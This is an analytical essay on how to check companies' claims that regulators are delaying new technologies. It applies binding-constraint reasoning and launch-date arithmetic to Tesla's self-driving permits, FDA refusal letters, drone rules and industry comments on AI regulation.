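# Checking Firms' Claims That Regulators Are Holding a Technology Back

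## What it means for a rule to hold a technology back

A regulatory delay is how much later a product launches because of a rule or the process of getting permission under it. Firms that develop new technologies often blame such a delay when they miss a launch date, saying that the product is ready but the regulator has not yet approved it. Tesla has told investors that its driverless taxis are waiting for permission in California, and developers of AI models have cited European law when they released a model late in Europe or not at all. Some of these claims are accurate. In other cases, the product did not yet work well enough or nobody had agreed to pay for it, so the missing permit did not affect the launch date.

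A legislator needs to know whether a rule or something else caused the delay. Loosening a rule that was not the obstacle brings no product and may leave the public less protected, while keeping a needless rule that was the obstacle deprives people of something useful. The cause also matters to shareholders. A queue at an agency usually ends, but nobody can say when an open technical problem will be solved, so the two kinds of delay should affect a share price differently. At Davos in January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that Europe and China would approve the company's Full Self-Driving system, which drives under the supervision of a human driver, in February. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk expected EU approval, and hoped for Chinese approval, by the end of the month, according to a Chinese news report, *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Reporters often have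 only the firm's account. When Tesla publicised its application in the Netherlands in November 2025, the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, declined to give details because they were commercially sensitive.

### Binding and slack constraints

The vocabulary for assessing such claims comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which reforms a poor country should attempt first when it has many defects and little political capital. In their model, each distortion has a multiplier, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government reduced that distortion slightly, leaving aside knock-on effects in other markets. If λ is zero, the distortion is not a binding constraint. The size of a distortion is a poor guide to its λ. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing by abolishing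 the tax if firms see little worth investing in.

A constraint on a product is binding if removing it would make the launch earlier or larger. It is slack if removing it would change nothing at present, even if it is expensive and irritating. A slack constraint can become binding as soon as someone removes the one that was holding the product back.

Hausmann and colleagues treat distortions as things that keep an economy below its potential. That part of their framework does not carry over to safety rules, which legislators may have written precisely to stop certain launches. A rule that keeps a dangerous car off the road is binding, but calling it binding is not a criticism.

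Mercer-Blackman objects in *Constraints to growth*, an article about development banks' use of the method, that it seldom yields priorities, since analysts can show almost any issue to be a major constraint in some context. The objection is weaker for a single product, which has a launch date and a finite list of permits, than for a national economy. It is still a fair warning about lobbying, because a firm can always find some rule that burdens it, so the firm has to show that the rule affects the launch.

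Obstacles to a technology fall into three groups: capability limits, meaning things the product cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably or safely enough; rules; and everything else, including cost, payment, liability, supply and demand. The history of driverless cars shows how easily an observer can pick the wrong group. Tillemann and McCormick (2016), in *This Could Be The Biggest Hurdle For Driverless Cars*, sorted the obstacles into cost, technology, consumer acceptance and policy, found remarkable progress on everything but policy, and called policy the last major hurdle. Some years later there were still few driverless cars, and Communications of the ACM's *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars* attributed this largely to technical problems. Software failed in "edge cases", situations it had not been trained for, and was poor at reading the intentions of pedestrians and other drivers. Liability,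 regulation and a shortage of chips also contributed. The US government had for years declined to regulate driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so federal rules are a weak explanation for why those systems did not become driverless.

### The launch date as the latest of several dates

Suppose that a firm can work on its technology, its permit and its other preparations at the same time. The product then launches when the slowest of them is done. If T is the month in which the technology is ready, A the month in which the regulator approves it, and C the month in which the last of the other conditions is in place, the launch date is

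L = max(T, A, C).

Without the rule, the launch date would have been max(T, C). The delay due to the rule is the actual launch date minus this counterfactual date.

Suppose the technology for a medical device is ready in month 40. The regulator begins a 12-month review in month 34 and approves the device in month 46, when it launches. Insurers agree to pay for it in month 44. Without the rule, the device would have launched in month 44, because hospitals would not have bought it before insurers paid for it. The review therefore delayed the launch by two months. The firm could truthfully say that the review took a year, and also that the finished device waited six months for approval, but neither figure is the delay. Cutting the review to ten months would remove the whole delay. Further cuts would gain nothing, because the device would still have to wait for insurers.

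The answer changes if the review can start only once the technology is finished, as when the regulator has to test the final version. The review then runs from month 40 to month 52, and the product launches in month 52. The counterfactual date is still month 44, so the 12-month review now delays the launch by eight months. Each month of engineering delay now also pushes approval back by a month. If the engineers had finished in month 32, the product would have launched in month 44 even with the review. The firm can therefore blame the regulator for the eight-month delay, but the regulator can reply that finishing the technology earlier would also have avoided it.

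Insurers may also wait for approval before deciding whether to pay for the device. If they begin only after the regulator has approved it and take four months to decide, the launch slips to month 50. Without the rule, they would have begun in month 40 and finished in month 44, so the overlapping review delays the launch by six months.

| How the steps fit together | Technology ready | Approval | Payment | Launch | Launch without the rule | Delay due to the rule |
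|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review overlaps with development | 40 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 2 months |
| Review starts when the technology is finished | 40 | 52 | 44 | 52 | 44 | 8 months |
| Review overlaps; insurers start after approval | 40 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 6 months |
| Review overlaps; payment comes in month 46 in any case | 40 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | none |

The last row shows a weakness in the definitions. Neither abolishing the rule nor speeding up payment brings the launch forward on its own, so each constraint looks slack when tested alone. Doing both moves the launch to month 40. Hausmann and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when studying whole economies, and judged most interactions between distortions too obscure to work out in advance. With one product and three dates, the combined effect is easy to calculate if someone thinks to check it.

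A more serious problem is that the model treats T as fixed, when a rule can change it. Engineers may spend months on documents that only the regulator wants. A firm may also stop work, or never apply, because it expects the rules to make applying pointless. The product of such a firm, called a discouraged applicant, has no approval date. The counterfactual launch date can only be estimated, so a firm that states the delay to the month should also state the assumptions behind the figure.

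### When the product cannot yet meet the rule

The model also assumes that one can tell when a technology is ready, which depends on what it has to be ready for. Ang (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* that Liu Xuan, a vice president of the Chinese driving-software firm DeepRoute.ai, told a conference in December 2026 that the technology was "mature enough" for driverless cars. Liu added that the firm needed more data to overcome some "long-tail problems", which are situations a car rarely meets. Both statements can be true. Liu was not blaming regulators, but a firm that wanted to blame them would only need to leave out the statement about data.

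An evidence requirement lets a product launch only after the firm has shown specified proof of performance or safety. For example, a car might be able to drive its route in month 30 but not meet the safety standard until month 46, when the regulator approves it at once. Without the standard, the car would have launched in month 30, so the rule delayed it by 16 months. If the car had met the standard as soon as it could drive its route, it would also have launched in month 30, so the capability limit delayed it by 16 months too. The rule and the capability limit each caused the whole delay, so it makes no sense to assign eight months to each.

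It is more useful to ask whether the required evidence is reasonable than to argue over the "real" cause of a delay. The evidence should bear on a harm the product could cause, and the maker of a sound product should be able to supply it in a tolerable time. The time matters because a car may be safe enough before its maker has driven the miles to prove it, in which case the requirement delays even a good product.

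Tesla's application in the Netherlands was such a case. Tesla was due to demonstrate in February 2026 that its system met the standards, and in November 2025 it urged Tesla drivers to contact the RDW to show their enthusiasm for that schedule. The RDW asked the public to stop because the messages took up staff time and would not affect the schedule. It added that it could approve the system only once Tesla had convincingly demonstrated that it was safe. The RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). The system did not fit existing EU rules, so Tesla used an exemption procedure that requires applicants to show at least an equivalent level of safety.

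That standard looks reasonable on its face, and other firms had met it for narrower products. The RDW pointed out that Ford already held an approval by the same route for hands-off driving on motorways. The agency also carried out more than 1,000 test runs and compared data from Tesla's test cars in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The process took more than a year and a half, but that total combines regulator days, when the file was with the agency, and applicant days, when it was with Tesla. Without a breakdown of the two, we can't tell how slow the agency was.

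After April, more of the delay was on the regulators' side. The Dutch authority had accepted the evidence, but its approval held only in the Netherlands until other countries adopted it or an EU committee voted for it. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, reports that by late November, 12 of the 27 member states had endorsed the system, three short of the number required, and the regulators had postponed their meeting again. Some of the hesitation, however, concerned the evidence itself. Traficom was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had sent the Dutch agency a list of questions within a week of the approval (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). The Dutch had also approved only a driver-assistance system, so their decision does not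 support any claim that a driverless Tesla is ready.

### Who gives permission, and why firms misplace the blame

In the EU, authorities such as the RDW must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, federal officials check them afterwards, and states decide whether cars may drive on their roads without a driver. Medical AI is regulated as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it in the United States, and in the EU government-designated certifiers called notified bodies do most of this work. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, don't need approval from an EU agency before release, but the AI Act, data-protection law and competition law all apply to them. No US statute sets up a general licence for these models, though the government has other ways to hold up a release. The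 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives permission for delivery drones in the United States, and national aviation authorities do so in Europe under common EU rules.

A firm may have reasons to blame the regulator even when the regulator is not the obstacle. Investors forgive a late permit more readily than a product that does not work, and a public complaint puts pressure on the agency and on legislators. Nobody has counted how often AI firms do this, but there are good figures on how drug companies describe the FDA's refusals to approve their products. The FDA said in 2025 that companies often misrepresent why it has turned them down. It relied on a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, who checked whether each statement in the agency's refusal letters appeared in the company's press release. They found a match for 93 of 687 statements, or 14%, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers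 make case for more transparency*, and the rate was hardly better for statements about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had called for a new clinical trial, companies did not mention it roughly 40% of the time.

*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers an earlier stage, at which the FDA declines to begin a full review because the application is incomplete. The researchers examined 103 such letters from 2008 to 2017, which gave 644 reasons for refusal. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the reasons. Most of the reasons were scientific, and in 27 letters the FDA noted that the company had not followed its earlier advice. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. The researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure, so companies probably disclosed less than these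 figures suggest. The letters concern drugs, not AI products, FDA staff did the counting, and a company that says nothing about a refusal has not blamed the regulator for it. Still, the figures show that a firm's public account of its dealings with an agency can omit most of the agency's objections. Here, too, the law generally barred the agency from correcting the account while the application was pending.

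Firms are sometimes right that rules are holding a technology back, as with drones in the United States. Under the existing rules, an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond the range of sight generally needs a waiver for each operation. The FAA approved 809 drone waivers in 2024, including 203 for such flights, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, which presents the industry association's case that waivers have become a bottleneck. The association lobbies for a new rule, and the number of approvals does not show how long applicants waited or how many gave up. But the government evidently saw a need for change too, since the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a standing rule for these flights in August 2025. The FAA reopened part of it for comment in January 2026 and sent a draft for White House review in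 July, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials were still reviewing it on 3 December, with a deadline due that month, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This record supports operators who say that the rules are out of date and the replacement is slow. It is less clear that the replacement will bring drone delivery at scale, and industry officials call it only a start in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line*.

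## Turning the complaint into a claim that can be tested

A complaint that regulators are holding a product back is often too vague to check. To show that a rule is a binding constraint, a firm has to name the rule, the product and the launch date that the rule has changed. Asking seven questions in order shows what the complaint is missing.

1. Who made the statement? A chief executive speaks for one company. A trade association speaks for many, and their products may be at very different stages.
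2. To whom? A firm has different reasons to exaggerate when it talks to investors and when it talks to an agency.
3. Which product? One brand name can cover several, some of them ready and some not.
4. Which rule? The best answer is a section of a statute or regulation, together with the agency that applies it.
5. Which place? A rule in one state does not explain why the product is missing from another.
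6. Which date? The rule must have been in force, or firmly expected, when the firm says the product was ready.
7. What would have happened without the rule? The firm should give a counterfactual launch date, or the size of the larger launch.

A firm that cannot name the rule holding it back may still be right, but it can hardly estimate when it would have launched without that rule.

The evidence to look for depends on the obstacle that the firm describes. Most complaints fit one of the five descriptions below.

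| Complaint | What the firm is claiming | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids the product | Someone lawfully sells a comparable product in the same place |
| Approval queue | A complete application is waiting at the agency | The firm has not applied, or the agency is waiting for the firm |
| Evidence requirement | The product is good enough, but proving it takes too long | The product falls short of the standard when someone tests it |
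| Uncertainty about the law | The firm cannot tell whether or how a rule applies | The agency had already answered the question, or the firm still does not launch after a favourable answer |
| Differing rules between places | Meeting several sets of rules costs too much | One version of the product meets them all, or the firm has not launched even where it accepts the rules |

These observations refute only the complaint as the firm made it. For example, a firm that has not applied for a permit is not waiting in a queue, but a ban or an evidence requirement may have discouraged it from applying. In that case, an investigator should test whether the ban or requirement is holding the technology back.

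### Tesla's earnings call of October 2022

On Tesla's earnings call of 19 October 2022, an analyst asked Elon Musk whether the company's Full Self-Driving software would still arrive by the end of the year, how autonomous it would be, and whether there were regulatory hurdles (MarketBeat, *Tesla Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). Musk replied that Tesla would release it by then to everyone who had ordered it. He said regulatory approval was "a separate matter" and that the software would not have it at that time.

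Musk also said the car was not quite ready to drive with nobody behind the wheel. He expected it to be close to reliable enough by the end of the year, and certainly reliable enough in 2023, when Tesla would also have the data to show regulators that it was much safer than the average human driver. Later in the call, he put the chance of achieving full autonomy at 100% and said Tesla would then need approvals that were "outside of our control".

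The speaker, the audience and the dates are clear, but Musk did not name a rule. He was also talking about two products: software that drives while a human supervises, and a car that needs no driver.

US federal law did not require approval for either, provided that the software ran in a car with ordinary controls. Niedermeyer (2019) explained in *What Are The Regulatory Barriers To Full Self-Driving?* that carmakers certified their own cars against federal safety standards, which did not mention driving software. A maker needed an exemption to leave out the steering wheel, but not to add driving software to a car already on sale. This was still true at the time of the call in 2022. Federal officials had opened 38 special investigations into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to Carrier Management (2022). Those investigations gave Tesla a reason for caution, but did not require it to get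 permission.

Some states did require permission. By 2019, 29 states had passed laws on autonomous vehicles, though few were a serious burden, and Florida and Arizona expressly allowed driverless cars. California had the most demanding rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Tesla already had a testing permit. To deploy driverless cars, it would have had to describe where they would operate, certify that it was satisfied they were safe, and accept liability for crashes. Tesla's supervised software needed no permit as long as it counted as driver assistance. The DMV could reject that label, as it had when Uber claimed that its test cars were not autonomous.

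The need for approval was not holding back the supervised software in the United States, where Tesla planned to release it without any. Tesla would need a permit for the driverless car in California, but Musk had just said that the car was not ready, so in October 2022 the permit was not what was holding it back. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith drew the same conclusion in Carrier Management's report: "The impediment is the technology." If the car had been ready, Tesla could have started in Florida or Arizona.

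Musk did not blame regulators for the absence of a driverless Tesla, but an investor could easily have concluded from the call that approval was the main thing left. The forecast for 2023 could also be tested. If Tesla had gathered enough data to convince regulators, it had good reason to apply for a deployment permit, and California's records show whether it did. Those records can also be used to check Tesla's later statements about the state.

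### Comparing what the firm tells different audiences

An investigator can also compare what a firm tells investors with its securities filings, in which companies listed in the United States must describe their main risks, and with its written comments to agencies. The statements should be about the same product and from roughly the same date. If a chief executive says that only a permit is missing, the filing should not describe basic technical problems as unsolved, and the comments should ask the agency to change the rule that the chief executive blamed.

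Each of these sources has its own bias. Earnings calls are full of forecasts, and Tesla opened its call with a warning that results could differ materially. Lawyers write the risk sections of filings to protect the company and tend to include everything, so a new or rewritten risk is more informative than one repeated every year. Agencies often publish comments, which gives firms a reason to leave out confidential details. A firm may also prefer to complain through its trade association. Statements to customers are a useful fourth source. When Musk told investors that full autonomy was almost there, Tesla was telling buyers on its website that the software required a fully attentive driver and did not make the car autonomous.

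In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), James Bettman and Barton Weitz coded the letters to shareholders in 181 annual reports. Companies blamed bad results on outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more than they credited such causes for good ones. In *The Justification of Organizational Performance* (1983), Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer found self-serving explanations in the letters of 81 companies, and these explanations were associated with later rises in the share price. Neither pattern proves that the explanations were wrong, because outside events do cause bad years. In a 2014 study of earnings press releases, Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Wang found that when a disappointing firm blamed outside causes, investors punished it less severely if more of its competitors also reported bad news. The same comparison can test a regulatory complaint. If a rule is delaying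 one firm, similar firms under the same rule should be late too, unless they have found a way to meet it.

### What companies named when the White House asked

In September 2025 the White House asked the public for much of the information that these questions call for. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited people to identify federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It asked for a description of each barrier, the application that would become possible without it and, where possible, its citation in the Code of Federal Regulations or the US Code. It did not ask for launch dates. Its list of barriers included "organizational factors", such as gaps in workforce readiness, which it acknowledged were not part of federal rules.

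The request had drawn 243 comments shortly before it closed on 27 October, compared with 10,067 for an earlier one on the government's AI plan, according to the LessWrong post *White House OSTP AI deregulation public comment period ends* (2025). Many industry groups and some think tanks asked the government to override state AI laws, speed up permits for data centres and broadband, and rely on existing standards, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). The request covered only federal rules, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) put the "patchwork" of state regulation first in its reply. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the government to remove the voluntary commitments that AI firms had made under President Biden, though these are not rules that stop a launch. The American Hospital Association asked more specifically for HIPAA,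 the federal health-privacy law, to override state law more strongly.

Some replies made only general arguments about regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, wrote that fragmented or overly prescriptive rules create fixed compliance costs that keep small firms out, and that existing laws already cover most harms from AI. To test the claim about small firms, an investigator would need to know which firm stayed out of which market.

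OpenAI's reply came from its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), who devoted much of an 11-page letter to electricity and manufacturing. Lehane named many federal rules and processes but did not cite the Code of Federal Regulations or the US Code. The requests cover all five kinds of complaint:

- **Queues:** Lehane wanted faster connections to the electricity grid, and faster reviews under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act.
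- **Evidence requirements:** Lehane wrote that the defence department's security reviews can delay AI projects for months even when the projects pose little risk.
- **Uncertainty:** Companies could not tell which of several overlapping cybersecurity standards individual defence offices would accept.
- **Bans:** OpenAI asked for legal immunity when responsible companies test whether their models can produce child-abuse material, since such tests may themselves be illegal.
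- **Differing rules:** A patchwork of state laws on national security could slow innovation.

These complaints are specific enough for someone to look up most of the rules. But Lehane did not name an OpenAI product that had launched late, or say when it would otherwise have launched. He also wrote in the letter that lead times for critical equipment often exceed two years, which is a reason to doubt that permits are always the binding constraint on data centres. A company waiting two years for transformers may gain nothing from a permit that arrives six months sooner.

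OpenAI's lack of citations fits a wider pattern. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. They did not report separate results for the White House request. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Businesses cited legal sources less than any other type of evidence, and trade associations cited them at more than three times the businesses' rate. This suggests that someone checking a firm's complaint should also read its trade association's comments. The researchers counted only explicit citations, such as footnotes and links, so companies that name a statute in passing, as Lehane did, may be more specific than their citation counts suggest.

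### Uncertainty as a cause of delay

Firms often complain that they cannot tell what the law requires. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that such uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. They cite a study which found that the first firm with a new type of medical device spends about a third longer in US approval than the firms that follow. The gap narrows when regulators issue clearer guidance. They also cite research linking uncertainty to slower development in nanomedicine and, in other sectors, to less research spending and fewer patents.

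This is good evidence that uncertainty slows firms down, but it does not show that uncertainty does more harm than strict rules. None of the cited studies compares the two directly. The device study measured time in review, which may be longer for the first device of its type because regulators have more safety questions about it. However, the effect of guidance suggests that unclear requirements were part of the problem. Another cited study concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, not product regulation.

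The article's clearest figure for harm to firms comes from a law that had already taken effect. After the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, came into force, profits fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2% at firms in 61 countries that were heavily exposed to EU markets. That figure can't settle the comparison either, because the GDPR imposed real obligations and also left firms unsure how to comply. The authors accept that some of its effects may be due to that uncertainty.

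A simple example shows how the answer depends on the numbers. A firm must spend an unrecoverable $10 million to launch a product. The product will earn $24 million if the regulator allows it and nothing if the regulator forbids it, with equal probability. Launching now gives an expected profit of $2 million. If the firm waits a year for the decision, it spends the money only if the regulator allows the product, so its expected profit is $7 million before the cost of the delay. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs it more than $5 million. Under a clear rule that added $6 million in compliance costs, the firm would launch at once and make $8 million. If the clear rule added $15 million, it would never launch. In this example, uncertainty does more damage than the $6 million rule and less than the $15 million rule.

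The best test of a complaint about uncertainty is what the firm does once the uncertainty ends. If the regulator gives a favourable answer and the firm launches soon after, the complaint was probably justified. If the firm still does not launch, something else was holding it back. If the answer is unfavourable, the obstacle is now a ban or an evidence requirement, and more guidance will not remove it.

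An investigator can also ask whether the firm tried to get an answer from the regulator. In 2019, Niedermeyer asked the California DMV how it would decide whether Tesla's software counted as autonomous. A spokesman replied that the department relied on the manufacturer's own certification and would meet with the company if it had questions. Tesla did not respond when Niedermeyer asked what it meant by "regulatory approval".

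## Reading the permit file

The quickest way to check a complaint about a permit is to find out whether the firm has applied for it. If it has, an investigator also needs the date of the application, the product and place it covers, and the result. Much of this is public and easy to look up.

### Where to look

Many regulators publish a register of the permits they have granted. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the firms at each of the state's three permit stages. In March 2025, thirty firms could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy. For driverless testing and deployment, the register also gives the places, hours, weather and speeds that the DMV has approved.

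A register of issued permits leaves out pending and refused applications. The agency's press office may provide that information. For Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026), the reporter asked the DMV whether Tesla had applied for anything beyond the permit it already held, and compared the answer with the state's test records.

When an agency is changing its rules, the docket shows what each firm wanted. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, published with the state's new rules in 2026, summarises each company's objections and answers them. Public-records requests can reach letters and meeting notes, but the results are patchy. When Aaron Greenspan requested its records on Tesla in 2021, the California DMV (2021) withheld some internal e-mails, arguing that disclosure would discourage candid discussion among its staff, and blacked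 out part of its notes of a call with the company. An agency has less reason to refuse a request for only the dates and types of a firm's applications.

Some files aren't public until the agency decides. The FDA's public database of cleared medical devices shows when the agency received and decided each application, but it lists a device only after clearance. Until then, the firm can show when it applied by publishing the agency's letter acknowledging the application. If a firm complains of a long wait but won't say when it applied, nobody should repeat the complaint as fact.

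### What the state of a file means

| State of the file | Usual reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Never filed | Slow review is not the cause | Whether the product needs this permit, and whether the rules discouraged the firm from applying |
| Incomplete | The firm has work to do | Whether the agency had said what a complete file contains |
| Pending | The agency may be the obstacle | Who has the file now, and since when |
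| Granted with conditions | The firm can launch within the conditions | Whether it has done so, and who proposed the conditions |
| Refused | The evidence fell short, or the law forbids the product | The agency's own letter |
| Withdrawn | Unclear without more information | Whether the agency had raised objections, and whether the firm applied again |

The first check on a missing application is whether the firm needed a permit. In 2026 people began to see Tesla's Cybercabs, which the company designed as driverless taxis, in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that these cars had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. The city's transportation department said that Tesla was therefore not testing an autonomous system and needed no permit, so Tesla's absence from the city's list of permit holders doesn't show whether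 a driverless Cybercab is ready.

Permit conditions need careful reading because firms often propose them. In March 2025 WeRide could test without a driver in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day and at up to 50 mph, while Waymo had approval for all hours, speeds and weather across a much larger area. If WeRide had blamed the DMV for keeping its cars off the road at night, the next step would have been to check whether the company had ever asked to drive at night.

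### Tesla's file in California

On an earnings call in October 2024, Musk said that California had "quite a long regulatory approval process". He said he would be "shocked if we don't get approved next year", but that Tesla did not totally control the approval. According to Reuters, he later said repeatedly that a driverless service in California was months away, pending approval from state regulators.

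Tesla did not apply for that approval in 2025. It held only the DMV's entry-level permit, for testing with a safety driver, and in February 2026 a DMV spokesperson said the company had applied for no others, so the DMV had no further application to delay. To run a driverless taxi service, Tesla would also have needed the DMV's other two permits and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial ride-hailing.

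Tesla had also barely used the permit it had. It logged no autonomous test miles on California's roads in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and its total since 2016 was 562 miles. The Bay Area "robotaxi" service it started in July 2025 was a chauffeur service whose human drivers used Tesla's supervised software. On an earnings call that October, Musk gave a different reason for going slowly, saying that Tesla was "paranoid about safety" and could probably release its cars in new cities but did not want to take the chance. That is a respectable decision, but the firm made it, not the regulator. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had blamed the technology in 2022, told Reuters that Tesla was implying it was ready and regulators were not, when in fact "regulators are ready, and they are not."

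Six years without a test mile is weaker evidence about the car itself. The DMV's annual count leaves out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains. It also leaves out driver-assistance systems, and so excludes the miles that Tesla's customers drive with the supervised software, from which Tesla may have learned a great deal. The count does show that Tesla had not begun the on-road testing that comes before a driverless permit in California, although it already had permission to test.

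Waymo, meanwhile, logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals from California regulators between 2014 and 2023, when it won permission to charge passengers for driverless rides. Musk is right that the process can be long, since Waymo's took nine years. But Waymo was developing its car for much of that time, and we can't tell how much of the nine years the regulators were responsible for without the filing date of each application. Waymo's approvals do show that California's system is not a ban.

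### A ban that did hold firms back

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), California did effectively ban driverless trucks while they advanced in Texas, because before 2026 its DMV could not permit autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The DMV lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. By mid-August two truck developers, Aurora and Kodiak, held the first permits to test in the state, Popa reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

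Before April, the state's files contained no truck permits or applications. They would have looked the same if firms had nothing to test, but the law banned truck testing. After the state lifted the ban, two firms applied and had permits within four months, which confirmed that the ban had been holding back testing. It is harder to say whether the ban also delayed commercial service, because the new rules require 500,000 test miles at each stage for heavy trucks. The Teamsters union has also sued to overturn the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

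### The rules since April 2026

The same rules changed Tesla's route. The DMV proposed them in April 2025, revised them that December and again in January, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. A maker of ordinary cars must now drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 in driverless testing before it can deploy, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis are unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

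Accounts differ on Tesla's position after February. In September, Khalifeh wrote that its driverless taxi service had officially launched in Texas, California and Florida. If that is right about California, Tesla went from an unused entry-level permit to a commercial driverless service in about seven months, and it should appear on both the DMV's deployment list and the utilities commission's list of robotaxi permit holders. Khalifeh may instead be counting Tesla's chauffeured Bay Area service, which the company also calls a robotaxi. Both lists are worth checking before relying on the September account.

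The file also depends on what Tesla calls its software. Teslarati reported that in January 2022 the DMV told Tesla it would revisit its decision to leave the supervised system outside the testing rules. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV may consider a maker's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when it decides whether a vehicle is autonomous. A firm that advertises a car as driving itself therefore gives the DMV evidence for treating the car as autonomous.

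### Was Tesla a discouraged applicant?

Tesla could reply that it did not apply because the rules made applying pointless. The file alone can't confirm this, because a firm whose product is not ready would leave the same empty file. Tesla did object to the draft rules in written comments in spring 2025. It opposed fixed mileage minimums, saying they oversimplified a system's readiness and ignored how hard the driving was. It wanted the state to judge performance and to count miles driven elsewhere. It said the proposed monthly reports on system failures, hard braking and disengagements (moments when the safety driver takes over) were overly burdensome and partly duplicated federal reporting. It also asked how the DMV would evaluate safety cases and how long decisions would take.

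Some of this was fair. Sidley notes that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, and cites research showing that a car would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a car that drove as well as people do would have well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 miles. Meeting the minimum is therefore almost no evidence of how often a car would have fatal crashes. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA (2025), wanted the DMV to set specific measures such as collision, injury and fatality rates. The DMV kept the minimum, which it had based on the records of firms that had already won driverless permits, but said it would not rely on mileage alone. It also agreed to count some out-of-state miles for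 heavy trucks, because their makers were already testing elsewhere. Tesla could have made the same argument, since it was running a small robotaxi service in Austin, but the DMV did not extend the concession to cars.

A rule can be unfair without being what kept a firm from applying. The DMV formally proposed the mileage minimum in April 2025. Firms could already apply for driverless testing under the older California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*, and six were on the driverless testing list before the proposal came out. The minimum can't explain why Tesla logged no miles from 2020 to 2024. It is also easy to meet, since 100 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days. A firm that expected the rule to pass, and had a car ready for it, would have been collecting miles in 2025 under the permit it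 already held.

The reporting rules are a more plausible deterrent. If Tesla had tested its software as an autonomous system, it would have had to report failures to the state, and it told the DMV that the proposed reports risked misrepresenting how its vehicles performed. But a firm's fear of such reports depends partly on how many failures it expects, and therefore on how well its technology works. Waymo and Nuro also objected to the reporting proposals in the same docket, and both already held deployment permits, so a firm that objects in writing, even in detail, may still apply.

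The DMV then conceded much of this. It dropped disengagement reports, limited hard-braking reports to roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, and aligned crash reporting with the federal requirements. If the reporting burden had kept Tesla away, Tesla should have started logging test miles in California soon after April 2026. The state's next mileage figures will show whether it did.

The best other evidence for a firm that says it was discouraged is a request for a variance, meaning permission to meet the rule in another way, because the firm has to show the regulator its data and risk a refusal. Tesla made such a request in the Netherlands through the EU's exemption procedure. In Texas, by contrast, a federal rule did not hold back the Cybercabs already on the road. ntv's *US-Behörde knöpft sich Teslas Robotaxis vor* (2026) reports that these cars had no steering wheels or pedals and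 were driving without the federal exemption they needed, and that Tesla faced heavy fines.

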